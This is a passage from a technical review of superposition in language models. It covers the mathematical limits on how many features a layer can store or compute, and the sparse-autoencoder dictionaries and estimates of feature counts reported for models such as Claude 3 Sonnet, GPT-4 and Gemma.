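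This part is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "soccer". When they swapped the amounts along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, it answered "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the intended word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The team then tested whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well. They recorded an activation vector after a request to talk about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Combinations of 16 token directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept vector. The team scaled this part and the remainder to the same size and swapped each separately. Swapping the token-direction part succeeded in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder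 succeeded in 5%. Swapping the remainder had no effect when the team also kept the concept from reappearing along the token directions in later layers.

The comparison somewhat favours the token directions, since the team chose them for their effect on the words a model produces and then measured which word it produced. It still shows that a concept's representation can have parts with very different roles, and that the part tied to words can be small. The other 93% of the variance need not contain 93% of the features, because variance measures how much the activations differ, not how many separate things they represent.

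Another experiment shows why a count of word directions would miss some features. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Asked to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the strongest readings. When the team instead asked which part of speech came next, readings related to adjectives appeared at three places in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical property in both cases, but the property's name appeared only when the model was asked about the part of speech.

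Tokens and concepts also don't match one to one in other ways. "Adjective" and "adj" are two tokens for one concept, and a concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own in the basic method. The team describes extensions that can handle longer names, but adding a direction for every phrase would bring back the problem of choosing which phrases to include.

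## How many features can a layer hold and use?

Counting words and contexts gave totals from about 50,000 features to hundreds of millions, but a layer usually has only a few thousand dimensions. Mathematically, the number of features a single layer can handle ranges from about a thousand to over a trillion, depending mainly on how many are active at once and whether the layer has to compute them or only store them. The examples below use a width of d = 4,096, the same as Llama 3.1 8B.

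### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for many more if we tolerate small overlaps. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of vectors of length 1 along them. Garg and colleagues give the standard proof, which uses random vectors. Fill each of m vectors with d entries, and toss a coin to make each entry +1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1, and the overlap of any two is an average of d random signs, typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 at our width. A textbook inequality, due to Hoeffding, limits the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ in either direction:

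chance ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair at all exceeds μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). This stays below 1 as long as

m < exp(dμ²/4),

and if the chance of failure is below 1, some set of coin tosses must succeed. At d = 4,096 the formula gives about 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2. Doubling the width squares the number, so a layer of width 8,192 has room for some 780 million directions at μ = 0.1.

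These figures are lower bounds, and the true maximum can be much higher. If we start with more random vectors and discard one from each pair that overlaps too much, the same inequality guarantees about 200 million directions at μ = 0.1 in the original layer. The formula is useless for very small overlaps. At μ = 0.05, it guarantees only 13 directions, even though the layer has room for 4,096 perpendicular ones.

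The Welch bound sets a limit from the other side. It says that among m directions in d dimensions, with m larger than d, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the table of all overlaps, which has m rows and m columns and 1s on its diagonal. The table has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to m, the sum of the diagonal. The squares of the entries have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues. That sum is smallest, at m²/d, when the d eigenvalues are equal. The diagonal contributes m, so the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least m²/d − m. For three directions in a plane the bound is ½, and the arrangement from the first section, with directions 120 degrees apart, attains it.

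When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d, which is also the typical overlap of random directions. Training can therefore do little to reduce the average overlap below this level, but it can still determine which features overlap with each other.

### Two features in one dimension

Even if a layer has room for many feature directions, interference between them may add up to too much for the features to be read reliably. If k features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps an absent feature by μ, the reading for the absent feature is kμ. At μ = 0.1, ten active features can produce a reading of 1, the same reading the feature would give if it were present.

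How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the layer stores x = z₁ − z₂, and a ReLU recovers each feature. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. Recovery fails only when both are active, because x is then zero and both seem absent. This happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p².

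The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and always read the second as 0, which gives an error of p. Sharing the dimension gives a smaller error whenever p is below ½, and one fifty times smaller at p = 0.01. Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison is slightly unfair, since the alternative could guess the second feature's average value instead of 0. With that correction, the two errors are equal at p = ⅓.

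Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent two features in one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature and how often both features were active. The networks represented only the first feature, represented only the second, or stored the two in opposite directions. They switched abruptly between these solutions as the settings changed. A simplified calculation explains the abruptness by comparing the error of each solution. The best solution changes suddenly where the errors of two solutions cross.

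Here, a linear reader leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained at every value of p, so it does no better when features are rare. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that for m independent features of equal variance in d dimensions, the best linear readings leave an average fraction of 1 − d/m of the variance unexplained. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 99.6%.

The measure makes linear reading look worse than it is, because it compares the error with the variance of a feature that is almost always zero. A reading that is typically off by 0.07 scores badly, but it easily distinguishes a feature at strength 1 from an absent one. A low score from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

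### Recovering the features by search

Suppose the reader can do any computation. Recovering the feature values is then a problem in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. The central result is that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every list of m feature values exactly, provided that at most k are non-zero. The reader picks, from all the lists that would produce the observed activation vector, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

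Levine's condition for this to work is that storing a list roughly preserves its length as a vector whenever the list has at most 2k non-zero values. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k non-zero values, gave the same activation vector. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero values, and the layer would store it as the zero vector. The condition rules this out because the difference has a positive length. At most one list with k or fewer non-zero values can therefore match a given activation vector.

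Random directions meet the condition once the layer's width, d, is large enough. The number of ways to choose k active features out of m is roughly (m/k)ᵏ, and the chance that random directions fail for a given choice shrinks exponentially with d. The width therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, which is about k log(m/k).

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate the role of sparsity. It represents red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with amounts (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, ⅔, ⅔) have the same vector, so they can't be told apart from the vector alone. If at most two of the three colours may be present, salmon is impossible and the vector can only represent dark red.

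The width a layer needs is proportional to k ln(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. With k = 100, this expression is 921 for a million features and only 2,303 for a trillion. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the number of features grows exponentially with width only if k stays fixed as features are added. If each feature is active on a fixed fraction p of inputs, then k equals pm, and the required width is proportional to m. For p = 1/1,000, and taking the constant that multiplies k ln(m/k) to be 1, each dimension supports about 145 features, or about 590,000 in a layer of width 4,096. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, doubling the width also doubled the number of features learned.

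Exponential numbers are possible, then, only if the additional features are ever rarer.

### What a fixed linear reading costs

A neuron in the next layer takes one dot product, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, so it cannot carry out a search. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide a layer must be if each feature has a single probe vector whose reading is within ε of the right value. This must hold for every combination of up to k active features, with values between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that nearly as much is necessary.

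The first half follows from the packing result. Choose directions with overlaps below ε/k, so that k active features can cause an error of at most k × ε/k = ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the packing formula gives a width of

d = 4k² ln m / ε².

For a permitted error of ½ and our width of 4,096, this covers nearly nine million features if four are active at once, but only 28,000 if five are. If six are active, it covers fewer features than the layer has dimensions.

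To prove the second half, Garg and colleagues suppose that the layer is narrower and look for a combination of features that causes an error above ε. They construct a table whose entry in row i and column j is the reading of probe i when only feature j is active. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a table with such a diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, there are enough of these pairs that 2k different features interfere with a single probe. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates only k such features produces an error above ε.

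A ReLU doesn't avoid this limit when the task is to detect whether a feature is present, although the two-feature example might suggest it does. If a neuron's output is positive exactly when the feature is present, its dot product must be higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it. A threshold on the dot product would detect the feature equally well, which let Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to neurons of this kind.

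The example of "cat" and "happy" showed that features' directions need not be perpendicular to each other if each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one long vector to every representation vector, and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, but the readings are still accurate. This is impossible if every vector has a length close to 1. When lengths vary, similar directions do not prove that two features interfere.

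### Typical inputs and worst cases

The limit of four or five active features comes from requiring accuracy on every combination of features, including the one in which all the interference has the same sign. On most inputs, some of the interference is positive and some is negative, so much of it cancels. The limit therefore doesn't rule out the idea that language models rely on superposition.

With random directions, an absent feature's reading is the sum of k overlaps, each about 1/√d in size and random in sign. This sum is typically about √(k/d), well below the k/√d it would reach if all the signs agreed. Suppose the active features all have strength 1 and a feature counts as present if its reading is above ½. The sum contains kd random signs, so the normal distribution describes it very accurately and gives the following figures for d = 4,096.

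| Active features (k) | Typical interference | False readings per million absent features | Features that give one false reading per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.0000004 | 2.4 trillion |
| 30 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 390 million |
| 50 | 0.110 | 3 | 330,000 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 690 | 1,500 |

Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative but needs no approximation, limits the chance of a false reading to at most exp(−d/(8k)). For k = 20 it gives 130 billion features instead of 2.4 trillion, so a figure around 10¹² is reasonable. Solving for the width gives d = 8k ln m. The width therefore grows in proportion to k, as it does in compressed sensing, and the factor of k² comes from covering the worst case.

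The layer's capacity shrinks quickly by the last row, where 100 of a million features are active and a reader would find about 690 false features alongside the 100 true ones. Keeping the average to one false reading per token would limit the layer to 1,500 features, few enough for each to have its own perpendicular direction, with no interference.

Much of this is due to the threshold. Absent features outnumber active ones by 10,000 to 1, so it makes sense to miss a few active features to avoid many false readings. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves about four false readings per token and misses about three of the 100 active features. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyzes the same choice for neurons that detect whether several features are active together. Capacity is exponential in d/k in either case, but a threshold at the midpoint reduces the number of features from m to the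 fourth root of m.

Interference also depends on the strengths of the active features, through the sum of their squares. Twenty features at strength 1 and eighty at strength 0.2 together cause about as much interference as 23 features at strength 1. Counting the active latents on a token, as studies of sparse autoencoders do, can therefore overstate interference. However, a threshold of ½ would miss the eighty weak features.

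Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove one guarantee that holds with high probability and another that holds for every possible set of active features. If the m feature directions are well spread in d dimensions and features are active independently at random, a suitable threshold recovers the exact set with high probability when the number of active features, k, is up to order d/log m. The guarantee for every set holds only for k up to order √d, even with an ideal arrangement of directions. In one of their examples, 50 directions in 25 dimensions each overlap with every other by 1/7 or −1/7, and the guarantee for every set holds for up to three active features. With four active, the reading for an inactive feature can be as high as 4/7, and the reading for an active one can be as low as 1 − 3/7, which is also 4/7, so a threshold can fail to separate them. They also show a set of six active features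 that a single threshold recovers exactly.

A model that predicts text can fail on rare combinations and still predict well, so the average guarantee seems closer to what it needs. But the features of real text are not active independently. Words and topics in physics occur together, and if their directions overlap badly, they will interfere on every physics text. Training could instead arrange these features so that they interfere less than random ones, or so that their interference is useful, as Prieto and colleagues found for the months of the year. We cannot tell from the table which of these happens in a trained model.

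The limited supply of training data is also a reason to doubt that any layer holds a trillion features. If 20 were active on each token, the average feature would be active on one token in 50 billion, or about 100 tokens in a corpus of five trillion. The amount of data probably limits the number of features a model can learn more than the number of available directions does.

### The cost of computing a feature

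A network also has to compute new features from the ones a layer already holds. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer can take only as many readings as it has neurons, however many features there are to read.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) worked out how large a network must be to perform some simple tasks. In the main task, each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is active exactly when both inputs are. A feature for "the" in physics texts, for example, is the AND of the token "the" and the physics context.

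The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network must compute the AND of each pair in an ordered list of M pairs of inputs. The architecture is fixed, so different lists need different weights. The weights must therefore contain at least as many bits as it takes to specify a list. Three outputs, for example, can come in six orders, and two bits can distinguish only four cases, so specifying the order alone takes three bits. For M outputs, the number of bits required grows as M log M.

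The bound hardly changes if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fraction e of the inputs. Two lists whose outputs differ on more than a fraction 2e of the inputs still cannot share the same weights, because no network could be close enough to both. Adler and Shavit show that enough such lists exist for the bound to hold.

A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, contains a number of bits proportional to d². It follows that the number of outputs is at most of order

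d² / log d.

At d = 4,096, d² divided by log₂ d is 1.4 million. This leaves out constant factors, which matter and which we can estimate by counting bits. One d × d matrix with 16 bits per weight has 268 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 12 million outputs. An MLP block often has eight times as many weights, which raises the figure to about 86 million. These numbers are far below the trillion features that the same layer could store with 20 active. They are comparable to the 50 million token-in-context features needed to cover a vocabulary of 50,000 in a thousand contexts.

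The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family, and Shi and colleagues stress that a particular task can need a much smaller network. They describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every possible pair of inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has an offset of −1, so it is active only if at least two of them are. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs. The width needed grows only as the eighth power of log m. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's bound, because computing every pair is a single task, so there is no list to specify. The construction is impractical at any realistic size, since the eighth power of log₂ of a million is 25 billion. A language model needs only some combinations of tokens and contexts, so it does have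 to specify which ones, and the bound of d²/log d seems more relevant.

Computation is demanding because of the number of outputs. *The Ball and the Box* reports that a layer can hold as many features when a neuron must reliably detect a combination of them as when it only has to recover them one at a time.

### Networks built by hand

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach their limit. A width of order √M log M is enough to compute M outputs in a fixed number of layers. In the simplest version, each input belongs to only one pair:

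- Each input feature has a random code, which is a set of neurons that it switches on. The average over the neurons in its code is 1 if the feature is active and close to 0 otherwise.
- The network gives both inputs of a pair the same new code. Each neuron in that code receives 2 if both inputs are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is.
- The network subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which leaves 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise.
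- A second averaging step reduces the interference from other pairs, and a threshold removes what remains. The output then has a fresh code, ready for the next computation.

Because the result is exact, any number of these computations can run in sequence. The full construction treats inputs differently depending on how many pairs they belong to, because an input in many pairs would interfere with too many codes.

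The construction assumes that only two input features are active at a time. For k active features, the required width rises by a factor of order k2ᵏ log m, and k2ᵏ is about 21 million at k = 20. The upper and lower limits are close only for extremely sparse inputs, which Adler and Shavit list as a limitation of their work.

A related construction by Hänni and colleagues simulates circuits about d^1.5 wide, or 262,000 at our width, compared with nearly d² for Adler and Shavit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to applying a threshold after each stage, whereas the design by Hänni and colleagues passes on approximate values and corrects them. Shi and colleagues think this difference is not enough to explain the gap, because the two results cover different tasks and have different guarantees about which inputs will work.

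### What training finds

None of these constructions shows that training would produce such weights. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. When they minimised the squared error, the network handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

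The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. One error of 1 counts as 1 on either measure. Four errors of ½ also add up to 1 when squared, but only to ¼ when raised to the fourth power. Language models train on neither measure, so we can't tell from the experiment which solution they find. But it does show that the same network, with the same data and the same room for features, can end up with 50 features or 100 depending on how the training penalises mistakes.

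Shi and colleagues describe how later researchers explained an earlier experiment in which a network of this size seemed to do better than the 50-feature solution under squared error. The set-up had accidentally mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. In another experiment, *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on the AND of every pair did not approach Adler and Shavit's limits, but it had plenty of weights and only its neurons were scarce, so the task did not require it to.

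There is some evidence that training can produce the designs people have built by hand. Adler and Shavit report later work in which small networks, trained in the ordinary way to compute ANDs, gave the two inputs of a pair a shared code much like the one above.

Hänni and colleagues showed that if an untrained layer is wide enough and has suitable random weights, a well-chosen probe can read the AND of any pair of inputs from it. If researchers counted every AND they could read from a layer as a feature, they would count many that the model never uses.

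### Numerical precision

With unlimited precision, a layer of any width could hold any number of features, because a single number could record the presence or absence of each one in its successive digits. Real models store each entry of a layer's activation vector with a limited number of bits, and Shi and colleagues give the resulting limit. If every entry lies between −R and R, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, then a layer of width d has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable states.

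A layer can hold far more bits than it takes to specify which features are active. At 16 bits per entry, a layer of width 4,096 holds 65,536 bits. Specifying which 20 features out of a trillion are active takes about 740 bits, and specifying which 100 are active takes about 3,500. Even at four bits per entry, the layer would hold 16,384 bits, several times what 100 active features require. Interference limits how many features can be read long before the layer runs out of bits.

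Rounding also adds a small error to each reading. If the errors in different entries are independent, a reading along any direction is typically off by δ/√12, whatever the width. With δ = 0.05, the rounding step is three times as large as the 0.016 that a feature of strength 1 along a random direction contributes to each entry. The error in the reading is still only 0.014, because the rounding errors average out over thousands of entries. Combined with the interference from 20 active features, this error reduces the number of features the layer has room for from 2.4 trillion to about 0.8 trillion.

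Measurements on trained models suggest that rounding errors do not act like independent noise. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports how storing activations at lower precision affects the latents of sparse autoencoders. Rounding weakened the latents' activations overall, whereas random noise of the same size in each entry strengthened them. Rounding also damaged some latents more than others, and restoring the most damaged ones improved the model's predictions more than restoring an equal number chosen at random.

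Precision matters more directly for the weights, because the limit on computed features comes from counting the weights' bits. Storing each weight of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in four bits instead of 16 lowers that limit from about 12 million outputs to 3.3 million. Adler and Shavit therefore see their bound as a limit on how far anyone can compress a model without losing some of its abilities. Shi and colleagues reply that this follows only if the model's tasks meet the proof's assumptions, which nobody has checked for a language model.

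## How many features have been extracted from real models?

The mathematical limits allow anything from about a thousand features in a layer to over a trillion, so the number has to be measured. The usual method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the layer. But the researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size, in advance, and a latent can be dead or fail to match anything the model uses. A dictionary of a million latents is therefore evidence of a million features only if there is some sign that a smaller dictionary would have missed features and a larger one would have had surplus latents.

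### The 2022 estimate

In 2022, a team at an AI safety lab looked for such signs. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes how the team built artificial vectors of 256 numbers from 512 known directions, with about five active at a time, and fitted dictionaries of many sizes to them. With a suitable sparsity penalty, a dictionary of 512 latents recovered almost all the directions, and so did dictionaries up to eight times as large. The team then considered how someone who did not know the number 512 could have worked it out, and proposed three signs:

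- Dead latents. Almost none appeared while the dictionary had no more latents than there were features. In larger dictionaries, the penalty could push the spare latents to zero.
- A plateau in the loss. With a well-chosen dictionary size, the team could vary the penalty over a wide range without much effect on the reconstruction.
- Agreement between dictionaries. Two dictionaries that are both large enough should contain the same true directions, while one that is too small has to merge some features or leave them out. The team matched each latent to the most similar one in a larger dictionary and expected the average similarity to peak when the smaller dictionary was the right size.

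They then tried all three signs on a six-layer language model with 31 million weights and a residual stream of width 256, and got conflicting results. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead ones, which suggested more than 400 features per dimension of the residual stream. The loss fell sharply at about 1,000 latents and was flat at around 32,000. The average similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so those of different sizes had mostly learned different directions.

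Conjecture called its evidence for the figure of 100,000 features very weak and tentative. It counted a latent as dead only if the latent stayed at zero for 3,000 batches of 256 vectors, so a single spurious activation in 768,000 vectors could keep a latent from being counted as dead. The researchers later suspected they had trained the autoencoders too briefly. In 2023 they repeated the exercise on a tiny model with 64 neurons in each MLP block, and very tentatively estimated that one block had 512 to 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron.

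### Dictionaries since 2023

Later teams mostly gave up trying to find the right size and trained the largest dictionaries they could afford or had a use for.

| Year | Model | Part of the model | Dictionary size | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Six-layer transformer | MLP block | Up to 102,400 | All |
| 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Varied |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1,048,576 | 1.03 million |
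| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Same | 4,194,304 | 2.7 million |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Same | 33,554,432 | 11.7 million |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | About 15 million |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Four places in each of 32 layers | About 32,000 or 128,000 each | Not stated |
| 2025 | An 18-layer model | MLP blocks of all layers together | 10 million | Not stated |
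| 2025 | GPT-4o | Residual stream, middle layer | 2.1 million | Not stated |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, five models | Residual stream, four layers of each | Up to about 1 million each | Not stated |

Templeton and colleagues reported that 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead in their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, from smallest to largest, and the live totals are calculated from these shares. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

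In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its latents were dead. They kept the k largest latent activations on each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. They also started each latent with the same direction for reading the model's activations and for rebuilding them, and trained the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Without measures like these, up to 90% of the latents died.

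These results make dead latents weaker evidence that a dictionary is big enough. In the middle dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 35% of latents were dead, which by the reasoning of 2022 would imply about 2.7 million features. Yet the next larger dictionary had 11.7 million live latents in the same layer. The share of dead latents depends a great deal on how researchers train the autoencoder.

The open suites are more useful for studying models than for estimating a total. For Gemma 2, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 dictionaries, which took over 20% of the computation needed to train GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor for Gemma 3, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. The new suite has the same range of dictionary sizes for the residual stream of the smallest model, with 270 million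 weights, as for that of the largest, with 27 billion. The matching sizes make the dictionaries easy to compare, but they are not evidence that the two models have the same number of features.

Adding up the latents in different layers' dictionaries doesn't give a total for the model either. What an early layer adds to the residual stream can still be there in a later layer, so the same feature can be counted twice. McDougall and colleagues combined latents from several layers' dictionaries and found that many represented more or less the same concept.

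A cross-layer transcoder avoids some of this repetition by learning to predict the outputs of all the MLP blocks together, so a single latent can contribute to several layers. Ameisen and co-workers trained one in 2025 with 10 million latents for an 18-layer model, or about 560,000 per layer, according to Shi and colleagues. *Gemma Scope 2* includes cross-layer transcoders with up to about 512,000 latents for its two smallest models. These transcoders are modest in size partly because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers.

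*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o, with 64 active per token. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 but has a much smaller dictionary, so the counts in the table do not rise with model capability. Laboratories may also have trained larger dictionaries without publishing them.

### London boroughs and chemical elements

Templeton and colleagues also started with concepts the model had learned and checked whether the dictionary had a latent for each. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept specifically. A latent for "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one for such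 physicists and "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, however, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had extracted.

Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, and those that rarely appeared did not. The team extended the test to cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and estimated how common each concept was by searching the text for its name. The search was imperfect because some names still had other meanings, such as "lead", which is also a verb.

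A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That frequency was about one mention in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and about one in 12 million for the largest. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

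Templeton and colleagues suggest that this may be related to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. If an autoencoder assigns its latents to concepts in order of frequency, one with ten times as many live latents will represent concepts ten times rarer. The rule held up to 11.7 million live latents, so there was no sign of a limit on the number of concepts the layer represents.

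The model may not have a separate feature for every borough missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, so a model could represent a borough through a combination of more general features. The test also considered only the five most active latents, so it could have missed a borough's latent that ranked lower. We also do not know whether latents are missing because the boroughs were rare in the autoencoder's training text or because they were rare in Claude 3 Sonnet's. The two texts were much alike, and a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. Fitting a new dictionary to text that mentions boroughs much more often would help to separate these two explanations. If latents for the missing boroughs then appeared, the model had probably already represented them.

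Chess is a useful comparison because researchers know exactly what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues report that in models Karvonen and colleagues trained on chess games, linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying properties of the board, while the best single latents scored 0.48. A shortage of latents probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the study's dictionaries had thousands of latents and there are only 768 combinations of piece and square. A larger dictionary might find features for some of the missing boroughs, but perhaps not all of them.

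### What the rule implies for rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues' extrapolation implies that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Such a concept would still occur 5,000 times in a training corpus of five trillion tokens, which gives the model many examples to learn from.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of the total, if we are willing to make some assumptions. Suppose that the model trains on T tokens, that it forms a feature for any concept that occurs at least r times, and that the rule continues to hold far beyond the dictionaries tested. The rarest concept with a feature then has a frequency of r/T, and the number of live latents needed to find it is about

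T/r.

If T is five trillion and r is 1,000, the estimate is five billion features. It rises to 50 billion if a model can learn a feature from 100 occurrences, and falls to 50 million if the model needs 100,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured.

The other assumptions are also uncertain. Five billion is over 400 times the number of live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and the rule could fail somewhere in between. The model may also represent rare concepts as combinations of common ones, in which case it has fewer features than the formula gives. The test used single words, but many features may correspond to things that have no name, which a count of named concepts could miss.

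### "Orders of magnitude short"

Templeton and colleagues did not give a total for Claude 3 Sonnet. They did not believe they had found anywhere near all of its features, even in the one layer they studied, and they did not know how anyone would recognise a complete set. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". Two orders of magnitude above 11.7 million would be about 1.2 billion.

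They argue that training a dictionary of that size would take too much computation, which is why nobody has done it. The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If each feature has to appear a fixed number of times in training for the autoencoder to learn it, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so the computation grows with the square of the number of latents. Learning a hundred times as many features would take 10,000 times as much computation.

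Gao and colleagues found slightly more favourable growth in practice. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder until it stopped improving grew as about the 0.65th power of the number of latents. A dictionary 100 times as large would therefore need about 20 times as many tokens and 2,000 times as much computation. They note that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the amount of data per latent would shrink towards zero.

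An autoencoder with a billion latents for a single layer of width 4,096 has about eight trillion weights, since each latent needs one vector for reading the layer's activations and another for rebuilding them. That is about a thousand times as many weights as in all of Llama 3.1 8B. Templeton and colleagues concluded that extracting all the features in all layers would take much more computation than training the model itself, and that the field needed far more efficient methods. Their suggestions included dividing the autoencoder into specialised parts and running only a few on each token, and using information about how activations affect the model's output so that the autoencoder could learn rare features from less data.

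Other public estimates are less precise. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its first suite of dictionaries for Gemma, it wrote that a language model can probably detect "millions or even billions" of features. This was an expectation rather than a measurement, made while explaining that only a few features are active at once. The arithmetic above makes billions plausible, but that arithmetic depends on the same untested assumptions.

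The largest figure is ten trillion, which the LessWrong post *how much superposition is there* takes as a reasonable upper limit on the number of concepts a model could conceivably have, or roughly one per token in a typical training run. The post also calculates that ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions interfere far less than 100,000 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2. This is consistent with a simple approximation, in which the largest overlap between one random direction and m others in d dimensions is typically about √(2 ln m / d). That gives 0.09 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

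So a layer has room for ten trillion directions. But training data is limited, which is a reason to doubt that a layer holds one trillion features and a stronger reason to doubt that it holds ten trillion.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

One could try to estimate the total number of features from reconstruction error, without identifying any concepts. Researchers usually express this error as the fraction of the variance in the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce, so an autoencoder that always output the average activation would have an error of 1. If a layer had a definite number of features, the error might stop falling once the dictionary contained them all.

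What researchers see is a smooth decline with no obvious stopping point. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell approximately as a power law in the amount of computation, provided that they divided the computation well between more latents and more training. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error that depends on the dictionary size F and the number of latents k that may be active at once. For k = 128 it becomes

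error ≈ 0.177 + 2.14 × F^−0.22.

Going from one million latents to 16 million lowers the predicted error from about 0.28 to 0.23. The first term does not depend on F, so it is a floor that the error approaches as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues had not been sure the formula should have this term, but including it made the fit much better. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, as we would expect if larger models have more features. However, they held k constant in this comparison, so another possible explanation is that larger models have more features active on each token.

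Engels and co-workers fitted a formula of the same kind to dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in a 2025 study that Shi and colleagues review:

error ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × F^−0.317.

The formula gives an error of 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 22% for one of about a million, and 19% for one of a billion. By this formula, even an unlimited dictionary would fail to reproduce 18.6% of the variance. Each doubling of the dictionary's size removes about a fifth of the error above that floor.

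### Why the floor is not a number of missing features

The same amount of missing variance can come from very different numbers of features. Suppose that 100 features of equal strength are active on each token, along nearly perpendicular directions, and the dictionary misses 18.6% of the variance. The dictionary then lacks about 19 of the features active on a typical token. If each missing feature is active on one token in ten, about 190 features are missing in total. If each is active on one token in a million, about 19 million are missing, and at one token in a billion, about 19 billion.

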